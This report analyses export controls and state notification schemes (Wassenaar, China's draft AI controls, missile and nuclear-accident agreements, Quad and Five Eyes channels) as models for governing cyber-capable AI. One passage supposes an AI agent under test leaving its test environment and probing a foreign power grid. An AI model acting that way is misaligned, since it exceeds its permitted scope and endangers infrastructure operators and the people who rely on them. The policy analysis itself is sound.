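In December 2013, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control exports of tools for "intrusion software". European companies had been selling spyware to governments that used it against journalists and dissidents, and Britain had proposed licensing the trade.

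The members defined intrusion software as software that avoids detection or defeats a device's protections, and then extracts or changes data, or makes a program run instructions from outside. They controlled products for creating, operating or delivering this software, such as the console a police force uses to run spyware on suspects' phones. They also controlled technology for developing it. They didn't control the software itself, because anyone who crossed a border with an infected laptop could then have counted as an exporter.

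Security researchers objected mainly to the control on technology. Many exploits fit the definition of intrusion software because they get past a protection and make a program run the attacker's instructions. A researcher who explained such an exploit to a foreign software maker could therefore be exporting controlled technology, even though the maker often needs that explanation to fix the flaw.

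Export licensing caused the same problem for incident response. When malware spreads, specialists in several countries share findings within hours, and they can't wait weeks for a licence to explain how it gets into systems.

In May 2015, BIS, the US export-control bureau, published a draft rule that would have required export licences for almost every destination, with a presumption of refusal for products that included zero-day exploits. The rule on deemed exports would have applied too, so an American company might have needed a licence to discuss a flaw with its own foreign engineers. Google said it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. BIS received more than 200 comments, most of them critical, and withdrew the draft for revision.

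The EU had put the same control into law at the end of 2014. While researchers worried that the text covered too much, Italy's licensing office approved the trade that had prompted it, giving the spyware company Hacking Team a broad export licence in 2015. Emails leaked that summer showed that the company had sold to governments with poor human-rights records, including Sudan's, and Italy withdrew the licence the following year.

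In December 2017, Wassenaar members exempted "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" from the control's restriction on technology. Vulnerability disclosure means working with the people or organisations responsible for fixing a flaw, and cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information with those responsible for dealing with an incident. The members also narrowed the control on products to those for creating, delivering, or commanding and controlling intrusion software.

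BIS published a new American rule in October 2021 that took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. Its licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, lets companies send most controlled items to most countries without a licence. The exception does not cover Iran, North Korea or other embargoed countries. It also restricts sales to the governments of a longer list of countries, and to most private buyers in China and Russia. Exporters can't use it if they know, or have reason to know, that the buyer will attack systems without their owners' permission.

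The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) came to judge an export by who receives it and for what purpose, as well as by its technical description. That approach suits dual-use software, but it requires exporters to investigate their customers, and a spyware company may lie about its plans.

Anthropic's reports to software makers, many of them abroad, can include a working exploit. The 2017 exemption for vulnerability disclosure was written for this kind of exchange. It may not cover an AI developer that sends the same exploit to a foreign AI institute, because the institute tests models and isn't responsible for fixing the software.

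The US directive of June 2026 had no such exemption for defenders when it took effect. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reported the complaint that the directive put defenders at a disadvantage. Researchers had made a similar argument in 2015.

### The Pall Mall Process

In February 2024, Britain and France started a voluntary alternative called the Pall Mall Process. It deals with the commercial market for hacking tools and services, including spyware, exploits and hackers for hire. Governments, technology companies, researchers and campaign groups take part.

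In April 2025, the Pall Mall Process produced a code of practice for states, which more than 20 governments initially supported. They agreed to set rules for their own use of hacking tools, oversee the agencies that use them, apply export controls where appropriate, and use their buying power to reward responsible sellers. Unlike Wassenaar's export rules, the code also covers how governments buy and use these tools.

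Britain and France could start the process without asking Russia. They could also invite companies from the beginning, which would matter even more for AI because developers have most of the information governments want.

The code isn't legally binding and sets no deadlines for sharing information with other states. Israel, home of the spyware company NSO Group, did not sign the founding declaration. A voluntary process can set out good behaviour without including important suppliers, and a voluntary AI scheme without American or Chinese developers would be even weaker.

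### Would a cyber-capable model fit on the list?

The existing intrusion-software entry would probably not cover Mythos Preview. It applies to products "specially designed or modified" to create, control or deliver intrusion software, and Anthropic says it did not plan the model's hacking skill. The entry would more plausibly cover a model that a developer had fine-tuned to write exploits. The general notes to Wassenaar's lists also exclude software "in the public domain", so the control would probably not apply to either kind of model if its developer put the weights online without restrictions on sharing them.

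Wassenaar members could add a new entry to their dual-use list. The criteria for adding an item include whether members can describe it clearly and objectively, whether they can control its export, and whether buyers can get it from non-members.

Chips do well on the first of these. The EU's newest entries use a chip's peak computing power and its performance per square millimetre of silicon, both of which a manufacturer can calculate from the design before selling anything.

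An export-control list can't set a simple technical threshold for a model's ability to attack a network, because someone has to test the finished model and the result depends on the test's settings. A list entry based on such a test would have to specify the token limit and the tools the model can use, and the regime's members would have to keep revising both. Training computation is easier to measure, but it doesn't show whether a model can write exploits.

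Exports of a hosted model are easier to control than exports of a downloadable one. Anthropic cut off its users within hours. The legal difficulty, as Hoefer (2026) points out in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, is that export rules were developed for separate transfers of an identifiable item, such as a file, while a hosted model is a service that customers can call at any time. Treating access to such a service as an export was new even in American law, according to Mayer Brown, so other Wassenaar members have no settled practice to copy.

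Governments can sometimes restrict a service by controlling the equipment behind it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), does this for rented computing power by controlling chips for data centres that serve Chinese companies. The rule could slow the training of a future model, but it would do little about a model that already runs in California.

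Export controls work less well when non-members offer comparable products, as China does with AI models. In May, the American testing centre judged the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the leading models, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. In July, the centre found another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, so a control on its American equivalent would mainly send customers elsewhere.

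Similarly, the US government restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s, but people around the world could get it anyway, and the restrictions mostly hurt American companies. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic's model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) identifies two differences with today's leading AI models. Their developers run them as services and can refuse users, and most models need a data centre to run. Both differences make controls more likely to work for a while, though the article notes that the attackers officials fear include states, which can afford data centres.

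Controls can therefore gain time, but only if they start quickly. Wassenaar's usual procedure is slow. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual Use Goods and Technologies Munitions List* (2022) is a technical document of more than 200 pages, and members normally approve changes to it once a year. They held no plenary meeting in 2020 or 2021 because of the pandemic, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022). In December 2025 they updated entries on lasers, cameras, parachutes and paragliders, among other things, but the chair's statement does not mention AI.

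States then have to change their own laws. The EU brought the December 2025 changes into force on 20 November 2026, almost a year later. Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones, so people could download a comparable model before the control on the original took effect.

### Russia's veto and the controls outside the regime

Even a well-drafted AI entry on the Wassenaar control list would need Russia's agreement. In 2024 the European Commission cited reports that Russia had blocked Wassenaar controls on emerging technologies, according to National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026). Russia did not block the 2025 changes, but many of those relaxed old controls on industrial goods.

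The Australia Group, which does not include Russia or China, recently tightened its control on an emerging technology, machines that build DNA or RNA. The control used to apply to machines that can build chains longer than 1,500 bases, the chemical units of genetic code, and the group lowered that limit to 500. This is only one case, and governments may agree more easily about biological weapons than about software. Still, it suggests that consensus can work for new technology when members broadly trust each other.

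Other states, including Spain, the Netherlands, Britain, Canada and the United States, have responded to the deadlock since 2023 by introducing similar national controls on items such as quantum computers and chipmaking equipment. In September 2024 the United States added an incentive by letting its companies export many of these items without a licence to countries that had adopted equivalent controls.

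The EU needed a legal workaround because its common list has to reflect commitments that member states have accepted internationally. In May 2025 the member states confirmed that they had accepted commitments on items that Wassenaar had not adopted. The Commission then added these items, including quantum computers and very powerful chips, to a separate series of EU entries. The states accepted more commitments on 15 April 2026, and those controls took effect in November. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* describes them as commitments "within the Wassenaar Arrangement", although the full membership had not agreed to them. Wassenaar therefore remains useful for drafting technical language, even when Russia won't approve the result.

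Countries outside the EU have followed. Norway normally copies the EU list into its own rules and will probably add the new items, according to Mondaq's *EU Updates Annex I To The Dual-use Regulation* (2026). South Korea added advanced chips and chipmaking equipment on 1 September. Yulchon's *Korea's Revised Export Control Of Strategic Items* (2026) attributes Korea's changes to decisions by the four regimes, but the EU lists its comparable chip controls as additions the regimes had not agreed by consensus. So Korea may have been matching its partners rather than carrying out a Wassenaar decision.

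This deals well with Russia's veto but less well with slowness, since the latest EU additions still took seven months to go from commitment to law. Matching worked for chips and chipmaking tools partly because a few cooperating countries make the most advanced ones. The main suppliers of cyber-capable models are the United States and China, so matching rules in Norway and South Korea would add little unless strong developers appeared there.

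States with matching controls don't automatically exchange information. Wassenaar members' duty to report refused export licences applies to items on the common list, so states that agree to restrict an item outside that list need a separate arrangement to tell each other whom they have refused.

### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export-control catalogue, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban exports of certain AI technology for generating malicious code and require a licence for some AI-assisted discovery of software flaws, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). Both entries have technical thresholds, and it is unclear whether a general-purpose model with strong hacking skills would meet them.

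The draft would also restrict the core technology of some large models trained on "important data", a Chinese legal category for information that could harm national security or public safety if leaked. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that a model would qualify if it had at least 2 trillion parameters or ranked among the world's top ten on measures including performance, usage and safety. Officials can count parameters easily, but a model might drop out of the top ten and escape the control because competitors had overtaken it, even though it was still just as good at breaking into networks.

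Under the draft, exports of open-source AI would get automatic licences and technology already in the public domain would be exempt, so the rules would do little to stop a Chinese developer from publishing a strong cyber model. They might give Beijing notice, though, because companies must already register exports of the listed technologies while officials finish the catalogue. In *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), ChinaTalk says no earlier revision included this requirement and interprets it as a way to collect data before deciding what to license.

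China and the United States disagree about whether using a hosted model is an export. The technology site IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reproduces answers from China's commerce ministry, which says that letting foreigners use a restricted large model through an app, a website or a programming interface would fall outside the control. Installing the model abroad would count as an export, though a company using its own overseas cloud could qualify for an automatic licence. The US directive in June, by contrast, required a licence for access to a hosted model. If the two governments agreed to report every refused export of a cyber-capable model, the United States could have to report a blocked subscription, but China would not, because it wouldn't require a licence for the same subscription.

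## What do arms-control and accident-notification agreements show?

States have warned each other about missile launches, reactor accidents and epidemics for decades. A long-range missile lands in about half an hour and a radioactive cloud can cross a border within days, whereas members of the Wassenaar Arrangement on export controls can take up to 60 days to report a refused sale. Agreements to warn of these emergencies are therefore a better guide than export controls to how governments might warn each other about a model due for release in a week, or an attack that has already started.

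The agreements differ in what triggers a notice, how soon it is due, what it must contain and whether the recipient can check it.

### The 1988 agreement on missile launches

A missile test can look like the start of a nuclear attack on radar, and leaders may have only minutes to decide which it is. On 31 May 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching any intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile.

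The *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches*, published by the U.S. Department of State, has only six articles. A notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the impact area. For a submarine launch, the sender can name a launch area as large as a quarter of an ocean, which reveals little about where the submarine is. The sender also decides how large an impact area to declare. A notice stays valid for four days, and the sender doesn't have to report a cancellation, or a delay within that period.

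Under these rules, an official fills in a few fields to send a notice, and the recipient learns little that its own satellites and radar wouldn't show a day later. The recipient can check the notice by watching the launch.

The United States and Russia exchange notices through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, which the US and Soviet governments agreed to create in 1987. Translators and specialists work there, so a warning doesn't depend on one leader taking another's call.

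*Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) found no reported disruption to missile launch notices since the US-Russian agreement to exchange them began, but it notes that most information about compliance is confidential. Russia stopped implementing New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear arsenals, in February 2023. It still promised to keep sending launch notices to avoid dangerous escalation, China Daily reported.

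In November 2024 Russia warned the United States before firing its new Oreshnik missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Russia called the Oreshnik a medium-range missile, a type the 1988 agreement doesn't cover. It apparently sent the warning because an unexplained launch would have been dangerous for Russia too.

In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to a much more ambitious scheme, a joint centre in Moscow where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would share early-warning data around the clock. It never opened, because the governments fell out over missile defence and couldn't agree on money, liability and tax. Alberque and colleagues conclude that narrow agreements about a real danger tend to last, while broad and intrusive ones often fail.

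A notice also has to reach the people monitoring for an attack. In January 1995, Russian officers mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a missile from an American submarine. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the message hadn't reached the radar crews.

### The Hague Code and China's missile test

The Hague Code of Conduct, a political commitment from 2002, extended launch notification to many more states. It began with 93 members and now has 145. Members notify each other of ballistic missile and space rocket launches, giving the general class of rocket, the planned time window, the launch area and the direction. Once a year they also outline their missile policies and report the number of launches in the previous year.

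The code sets no minimum notice period, according to its text in the Acronym Institute's *Ballistic Missile Code of Conduct Launching Conference, The Hague, November 25-26*. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Sweden, points out that the code also has no mechanism to verify what members declare. Members with satellites can check the declarations themselves, but most members have none.

Compliance has been patchy. Russia started sending notices under the code in 2004 and suspended them in 2008, complaining that the United States wasn't complying. The United States had held off sending notices while it waited for a separate system with Russia, and began in June 2010, hoping Russia would resume. According to Alberque and colleagues, outsiders can't tell whether either country complies today. The United States also said at the outset that it might launch without notice in wartime, when a misunderstanding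 would be most dangerous.

China, Pakistan, Iran and North Korea never joined. On 6 July 2026 a Chinese submarine fired a missile with a dummy warhead into the South Pacific, where it landed about 300 kilometres east of Tonga, according to Taiwanese sources cited in the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026). China's defence ministry said it had told the relevant countries in advance and that this showed openness, according to Global Times' *China's advance notification of submarine missile launch test shows openness, transparency* (2026).

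AsiaOne's *US criticises China for short notice ahead of missile test* (2026) reports that a US official said China had given only a few hours' notice of its missile test and too little detail. The Los Angeles Times' *China test-launches a ballistic missile in the South Pacific* (2026) quotes New Zealand's foreign minister, who also said China had informed his government only hours before. The newspaper's summary says Washington had no advance notice, but the US official's account is more direct evidence.

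China and the United States have no agreement that sets a deadline or a form for these notices, so both could claim to be right. On 11 August, 41 governments asked all countries that launch such missiles to give at least 24 hours' notice. Their *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (Ministry for Foreign Affairs of Finland, 2026) asks for the same four details as the Hague Code.

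China accepts firmer rules with Russia. Under a 2009 agreement, the two countries notify each other of certain launches in advance and confirm them within 48 hours of the launch. Each can skip the advance notice for a couple of launches a year, an exemption that may have made the agreement acceptable to a government that values secrecy highly. In 2020, the two countries extended the agreement for ten years.

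India and Pakistan agreed in 2005 to give each other at least three days' notice of ballistic missile tests. The agreement doesn't cover cruise missiles, and in March 2022 India accidentally fired one that flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistani airspace. No rule covered such an accident. Although India had good reason to explain it quickly, it didn't use its hotlines to Pakistan and acknowledged the accident only two days later.

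### The convention after Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. Two days later, radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, and engineers worked out that the contamination came from elsewhere. The Soviet Union announced the accident that evening. Governments then negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which opened for signature in September and entered into force in October.

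A country must notify the International Atomic Energy Agency and the states that could be affected when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and matter for safety in another state. It must do so "forthwith", which conveys urgency but sets no deadline in hours. The first message covers the time, place and nature of the accident. Later messages add the suspected cause, what was released, the weather, radiation readings and any protective measures. The country must also respond promptly when an affected state asks for more information.

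The convention covers accidents at private companies' facilities as well as the state's own. The government is responsible for any operator under its jurisdiction, so it needs a way to make operators report accidents to it.

Deciding whether a release could matter for another country's safety requires some judgement. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that doesn't occur naturally in the air. No country reported an accident. A large group of scientists later traced the cloud to the southern Urals and suggested the Mayak nuclear complex as the likely source. Russia denied that Mayak was the source. The levels in Europe were too low to harm anyone, so even a country that knew it was responsible could have argued that the convention didn't require it to notify others.

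States can choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. In August 2019, an explosion at a Russian naval test site killed five nuclear specialists and briefly raised radiation levels in a nearby city. Several Russian stations in the international network that detects nuclear tests then stopped sending data, which shows that outside monitoring is weaker when the state under suspicion runs the nearest sensors.

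### Disease outbreaks

The International Health Regulations, which members of the World Health Organization (WHO) revised in 2005, have a decision tool for events that are harder to classify than a missile launch. A single case of smallpox, SARS, wild polio or a new type of human influenza always requires a notice. For other events, national officials answer four questions:

- Is the impact on public health serious?
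- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If two answers are yes, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours of finishing its assessment. Officials have up to 48 hours to assess an urgent report. A local doctor or mayor who doesn't pass on a report can therefore delay the process before any deadline applies.

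The WHO can use news reports and other unofficial sources without waiting for a country to notify it. It can then ask the country to confirm the reports, and the country must give an initial reply within 24 hours. If the country refuses to cooperate and the danger justifies it, the WHO can tell other governments what it knows.

This helped only partly in Wuhan. On 31 December 2019 the WHO's office in China found a statement about a pneumonia outbreak on the website of Wuhan's health authority. The WHO asked the Chinese government for information on 1 January and got it on 3 January, after the 24 hours had passed. Chinese laboratories had decoded most or all of the virus's genome by then, but the sequence, which other countries needed to build tests, became public only on 11 January. Governments could have the same trouble with AI if they receive a notice that a model is dangerous without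 the details defenders need.

A prompt notice can also hurt the country that sends it. South Africa reported the Omicron coronavirus variant on 24 November 2021, and within days many governments had banned flights from southern Africa. South African officials complained that other countries were punishing them for good science. Under the regulations, governments should avoid needless travel restrictions, but the WHO can't penalise those that don't. A government that reports a dangerous American or Chinese model may similarly fear that other countries will ban it.

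### Annual returns on biological research

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but does not provide for inspections. To build some trust, its members agreed in 1986 to exchange information every year, and in 1991 they agreed to share more. The returns, due each year on 15 April, cover high-security laboratories, defensive research programmes, unusual outbreaks, relevant laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories.

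These returns are due on a schedule, so no official has to decide whether an event is serious enough to report. Even so, in most years until the early 2020s, fewer than half of the members sent one. In recent years, about 100 of more than 180 members have. Some of the others have few laboratories to declare and few officials to fill in the forms, so a missing return isn't necessarily a sign of concealment.

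False returns are a worse problem. The Soviet Union took part from 1987 while secretly running the largest biological weapons programme in history. Russia admitted the programme had existed in its return for 1992. Inspectors had not exposed it, though defectors had described it to Western governments. A recipient with no other source may be unable to tell a false return from an honest one.

Inspectors do check declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires states to report certain chemicals and the factories that handle them. According to the OPCW (2026), which runs the inspections, 66 states had declared relevant activities for the previous year by the deadline of 31 March 2026, and six had reported that they had none. This total of 72 isn't comparable with the higher number of returns on biology, because many countries have no chemical industry that they need to declare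 every year.

### The cyber agreements

In June 2013 Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin agreed to use the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers for questions about cyber incidents. If an attack appeared to come from the other country's territory, officials could send a formal inquiry over a line that staff already monitored. The presidents also set up a direct phone line between senior security officials and arranged for the two countries' computer emergency teams to exchange technical data about malicious software.

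The best-known inquiry went to Moscow on 31 October 2016, when the Obama administration reportedly warned Russia to stop interfering in the US election. Russian hackers had broken into the Democratic Party's computers more than a year earlier. The message arrived, but Russia could not be forced through this channel to admit anything. Under the 1988 agreement, the state planning a launch sends the notice, whereas here the victim must discover the attack before it can ask about it.

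The 57 members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), including the United States, Russia and Ukraine, adopted 11 voluntary cyber measures in 2013 and five more in 2016. Members name a contact point, share their views on threats and can ask for consultations when an incident might cause political or military tension. One of the later measures encourages members to report software flaws responsibly and share remedies. This would also suit flaws found by AI models.

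These arrangements did little to restrain a government that had decided to attack. In February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops entered Ukraine, hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems there and in other European countries. The EU, Britain and the United States blamed Russia.

The UN opened a global directory of cyber contacts in May 2024, and well over 100 states have joined. Each can name a diplomat and a technical specialist, and the UN regularly sends test messages to see who answers. An official in Kenya who discovers an attack can use the directory to look up whom to call in Brazil, but it doesn't oblige either country to call the other.

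None of the three cyber arrangements requires a state to report a particular event by a particular time. A state that reports nothing therefore breaks no commitment, and nobody can calculate a compliance rate. The US-China channel for AI incidents could have the same problem if the two governments don't agree on what they must report.

### The agreements compared

| Agreement | Trigger | Deadline | Main contents | Outside check |
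|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet launch agreement, 1988 | Launch of a long-range missile | At least 24 hours before | Date, launch area, impact area | Satellites and radar |
| Hague Code, 2002 | Launch of a ballistic missile or space rocket | Before launch, with no set period | Class, time window, launch area, direction | Members' own satellites and radar |
| Early Notification Convention, 1986 | Radioactive release that could matter for another state's safety | "Forthwith" | Time, place, cause, release, weather, protective measures | Radiation monitors in other countries |
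| International Health Regulations, 2005 | A listed disease, or two yes answers to four questions | 24 hours after assessment | Cases, deaths, laboratory results, health measures | WHO inquiries based on unofficial reports |
| Biological Weapons Convention returns | Calendar | 15 April each year | Laboratories, defence programmes, outbreaks, vaccine factories | No inspections |
| US-Russia cyber measures, 2013 | A government's concern about an incident | None | Inquiry and any reply | None |
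| OSCE cyber measures, 2013 and 2016 | A member's own choice | None | Contacts, policies, threats, requests for talks | None |
| UN cyber directory, 2024 | A member's own choice | None | Contact details and messages | Test messages show only who answers |

### Why some notices arrive

States reliably give notice of missile launches when the other side will see the launch anyway. Hiding a test would gain the sender very little, and the recipient's satellites would expose a false notice the next day. Radiation detectors similarly made it hard to hide the Chernobyl accident. Soviet weapons laboratories produced no comparable signal for other states to detect, and false declarations about them went uncorrected for years.

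A model's abilities are much more like those laboratories. A satellite can photograph a data centre and show that it is using a lot of electricity, but not whether the model inside can write an exploit. Even the developer has to test the model to find out. If Anthropic had told no one about its results with Mythos Preview, another government would have had no simple way to learn of them.

The 1988 agreement also works because a country that fires a missile without warning could provoke a nuclear attack on itself. A government that says nothing about a new AI model takes no comparable risk, because nobody will mistake the model's release for an attack. Silence may even give that government's spies a few more months to use the model before others patch their systems.

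If an AI agent being tested on the open internet strays outside its test environment and starts probing a foreign power grid, the grid's operators will see an intrusion from American or Chinese servers and may suspect that country's government. The developer's government would then have a strong reason to explain quickly what happened. Missile agreements are therefore a better precedent for reporting accidents with AI agents than for sharing test results, provided that the developer notices the accident and tells its own government.

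Fixed forms also help, because an official who only has to fill in a missile launch's date, launch area and impact area doesn't need to negotiate the wording or ask a minister how much to reveal. AI institutes could use a similar form to report the settings behind a test score. Defining what should trigger a notification is harder for them, because hacking ability, unlike a missile launch, is a matter of degree. The International Health Regulations show that governments can set out such a judgement as a short series of questions, though they can still disagree about the answers.

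States have shared data on missile performance more reluctantly than launch notices, and only as part of much broader agreements. The 1988 agreement covers when and where a missile will fly, but not how well it performs. Under START I, a 1991 treaty, the two countries also exchanged telemetry, the measurements that a missile transmits in flight about its speed, guidance and other systems. That treaty and its telemetry rules expired in 2009, and New START provided for a much smaller exchange. A company's notice of when it will release an AI model resembles the 1988 notices, while an evaluation result is closer to telemetry.

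Even a notice that gives only dates can help a rival. Alberque and colleagues list "intelligence cueing" among the risks of launch notices, meaning that the recipient learns when to point its sensors. A rival AI laboratory that knew a release date in advance could bring forward its own release, or prepare to copy the new model through distillation on the first day.

Governments also control their own missiles, while private companies control most cyber-capable models. The nuclear accident convention handles private operators by making each state responsible for those under its jurisdiction. A government can meet that obligation only if operators are required to report to it. The United States could not guarantee early notice of every American model, because the scheme in the June executive order is voluntary.

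### How much of a model can outsiders see?

Claims about models that developers release are easier to check than claims about secret laboratories. Once a company publishes a model's weights, any competent institute can measure what the model can do. Britain and the United States published their tests of Kimi K3 a week after the model appeared. If Moonshot had told the Chinese government that the model couldn't attack networks, and Beijing had repeated this to other governments, they could soon have found out that it was wrong.

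The prospect of a later test can also encourage governments to report accurately. A government that plays down a model's capabilities will look dishonest or incompetent if foreign institutes contradict it a month later. Soviet officials who submitted false declarations about biological research did not face this risk, because their laboratories stayed closed to outsiders.

Later testing has limits. An institute that tests a hosted model as an ordinary customer sees it with its safeguards on, and the developer can watch the test and block the account. If a company keeps a model for selected partners, the institute can test it only with the company's permission. A model that an intelligence agency builds for its own use may never be tested by outsiders. After an open-weight release, independent testing can correct a misleading notice, but the released weights can't be recalled.

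The tests are also less conclusive than a radar track. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes evaluation as an immature science that can't certify a model as safe. It cites an argument that a model which fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. Inferring safety from failure is doubtful for cyber tests, since AISI found that models may fail only because they run out of tokens. So a foreign institute that gets a lower score than the notice reported hasn't shown that the notice was false.

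Governments can observe a model's training more easily than its abilities. Scholefield and colleagues repeat the argument for using computing power as a trigger because chips are physical objects from a few suppliers, so governments can detect and count them. A notice based on the size of a training run would be fairly objective, like a launch notice. But it would reveal little about the model's hacking skill, and better methods keep reducing the amount of computing a given skill requires. A state also can't be sure which model a rival's data centre is training unless the rival lets in foreign inspectors, as some proposals for an AI agency would require.

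Misuse of AI models also leaves traces. *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (Rice and Lindsey Curtet, 2025), a report on lessons from cyber diplomacy, argues that recent work by threat researchers shows it is feasible to track how attackers use AI. It calls for clear guidelines and platforms for reporting such use. The case is strongest for hosted models, because a developer can search its own logs for accounts asking for exploits. When an attacker runs an open-weight model on a private machine, no company keeps such a log. The victim sees the intrusion but often can't tell whether a person or a model carried it out.

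## Could the Quad, the Five Eyes or the G7 run a notification scheme?

The United States and Russia send each other missile notices through centres staffed by translators and specialists. A scheme for cyber-capable AI models would also need secure lines and people to read the notices. Three existing groups of states, the Quad, the Five Eyes and the G7, could provide some of this. A fourth, the US-led supply-chain initiative Pax Silica, is setting up working groups that could do this work.

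All four dealt with AI and security in 2026. None announced a commitment to notify members about models or to review them.

### The Quad

The Quad (Australia, India, Japan and the United States) has no founding treaty, headquarters or permanent staff. Diplomats in the four foreign ministries handle its work between meetings, so a warning sent outside working hours might not be read promptly.

Cyber officials from the four countries met in Singapore on 13 October. All four came from foreign ministries, and they "exchanged views" on cyber threats and promised to keep cooperating closely, according to the Japanese statement that IANS quotes. Officials like these could negotiate a notification scheme, but they don't test models, so the NSA and the AI institutes would have to supply the information.

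The foreign ministers met in Atlanta on 31 October for about 40 minutes. They said they intended to provide more than $85 million to expand access to "trusted" AI in the Indo-Pacific, partly through a new SI Accelerator. They also agreed to look for weak points in the supply of chips and AI hardware before they cause disruptions. According to a report by the news agency ANI in The Tribune, the ministers didn't say how much each country would pay or how they would divide the money.

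The leaders' summit expected in November took place in Manila on the 17th. It was the first in more than two years, according to Hindustan Times' *Quad leaders unveil initiatives to boost Indo-Pacific trade, connectivity; oppose coercion* (2026). The leaders said that cyber incidents in the region were quickly becoming larger and more frequent, and promised closer cooperation on cybersecurity. Their text, on the Australian Prime Minister's website, doesn't name the agencies that will cooperate or the information they will exchange. It contains nothing about notifying other members of AI models or reviewing the models, and ANI's account of the Atlanta statement mentions no such plan either.

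The Manila text is more specific about maritime cooperation. The leaders launched a scheme to share information about activity at sea, and their patrol aircraft will take part in a joint exercise near Guam in March 2027. The Quad can evidently agree on practical exchanges when all four governments want them. In 2022 its leaders also promised to share information about threats to critical infrastructure, and officials could plausibly treat warnings about AI models as covered by that promise.

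However, a scheme that needed the leaders' approval at every step would be fragile. India couldn't host a summit because Trump wouldn't travel there without a trade deal, according to The Star's *Quad foreign ministers fight for relevance in New Delhi* (2026). The foreign ministers still met three times in 2026. Routine notices between officials would be more likely to continue during a tariff dispute.

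### India's position

India belongs to neither the Five Eyes intelligence arrangements nor the international network of AI institutes. Japan is also outside the Five Eyes, but it belongs to the network and is an American treaty ally.

India can receive some American secrets. It signed an agreement with the United States on protecting military information in 2002, and another in 2018 that gave its forces access to encrypted American communications equipment. Japan has its own agreements with each of the other three Quad members. But these agreements are bilateral and mostly concern military information, so they don't provide a ready-made channel for telling all four governments about a commercial AI model. Under originator control, American permission to share information with Japan would not cover sharing it with India.

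Officials in Washington would also worry about who else might receive the information, because India buys Russian weapons and belongs to BRICS, which includes Russia and China. India has avoided joining an alliance against China. Xi Jinping has objected to the Quad as an attempt to encircle his country, Hindustan Times notes. In Atlanta the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, said the Quad "is not an anti-China or anti-anybody coalition", according to Jiji Press's *Japan, 3 Others Pledge 85 M. Dlrs for Indo-Pacific AI Access* (2026). A secret channel for discussing Chinese models would make Rubio's claim harder to believe.

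Including India would still be useful in practice, because Indian companies run computer systems for banks, retailers and airlines around the world. A warning that doesn't reach India may miss the engineers who would install the patches. India also has information to share, since it has required companies since 2022 to report many kinds of cyber incident to its national response team within six hours, a much shorter deadline than those the EU sets for AI developers.

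A Quad pilot should start with unclassified notices. When a developer releases a cyber-capable model, one member's cyber agency could send the others a page giving the model's name, who can use it, what published tests have found and what network operators should do. The others would confirm receipt and pass the advice to hospitals and utilities.

The four governments could also send the notices to countries that receive help from the SI Accelerator. A Pacific island ministry that gets AI tools through the programme could also get warnings about AI-assisted attacks. The notices would arrive too late to influence a release, but they would tell many small operators who don't follow AI news something useful. The pilot would also show whether the four governments can send simple notices on time before anyone trusts them with secret information.

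### The Five Eyes

The Five Eyes are Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The arrangement grew out of a 1946 agreement between Britain and the United States to share intercepted communications. The five signals intelligence agencies exchange secrets every day over classified networks and post staff in each other's offices.

One of these agencies is the NSA, whose director decides which models count as "covered frontier models" under the June executive order. The director already has secure lines to four foreign governments, and neither the Quad nor the G7 has a connection this direct.

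On 22 June the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies issued a joint statement on the cyber risks of AI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies issued statement on cyber risks* (2026). They could still agree on a public warning even though, ten days earlier, the United States had cut off foreign users from Anthropic's two newest models. Britain had failed to get an exemption despite the agencies' close relationship.

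The five countries' home affairs and security ministers went further in Sydney on 25–26 August, when they discussed which "characteristics of an artificial intelligence model" might require extra government scrutiny, according to the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026). Officials could use an agreed list of these characteristics to decide when to send a notice. But the ministers published no list and didn't say which government would scrutinise a model or whether it would tell the others.

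They also promised to work with industry on "timely access to frontier models" to strengthen cybersecurity, but the text doesn't specify who should get access or how soon. The next month, Britain's AISI still didn't have Anthropic's newest model, Mythos 5.1, so the promise had not yet made an obvious difference.

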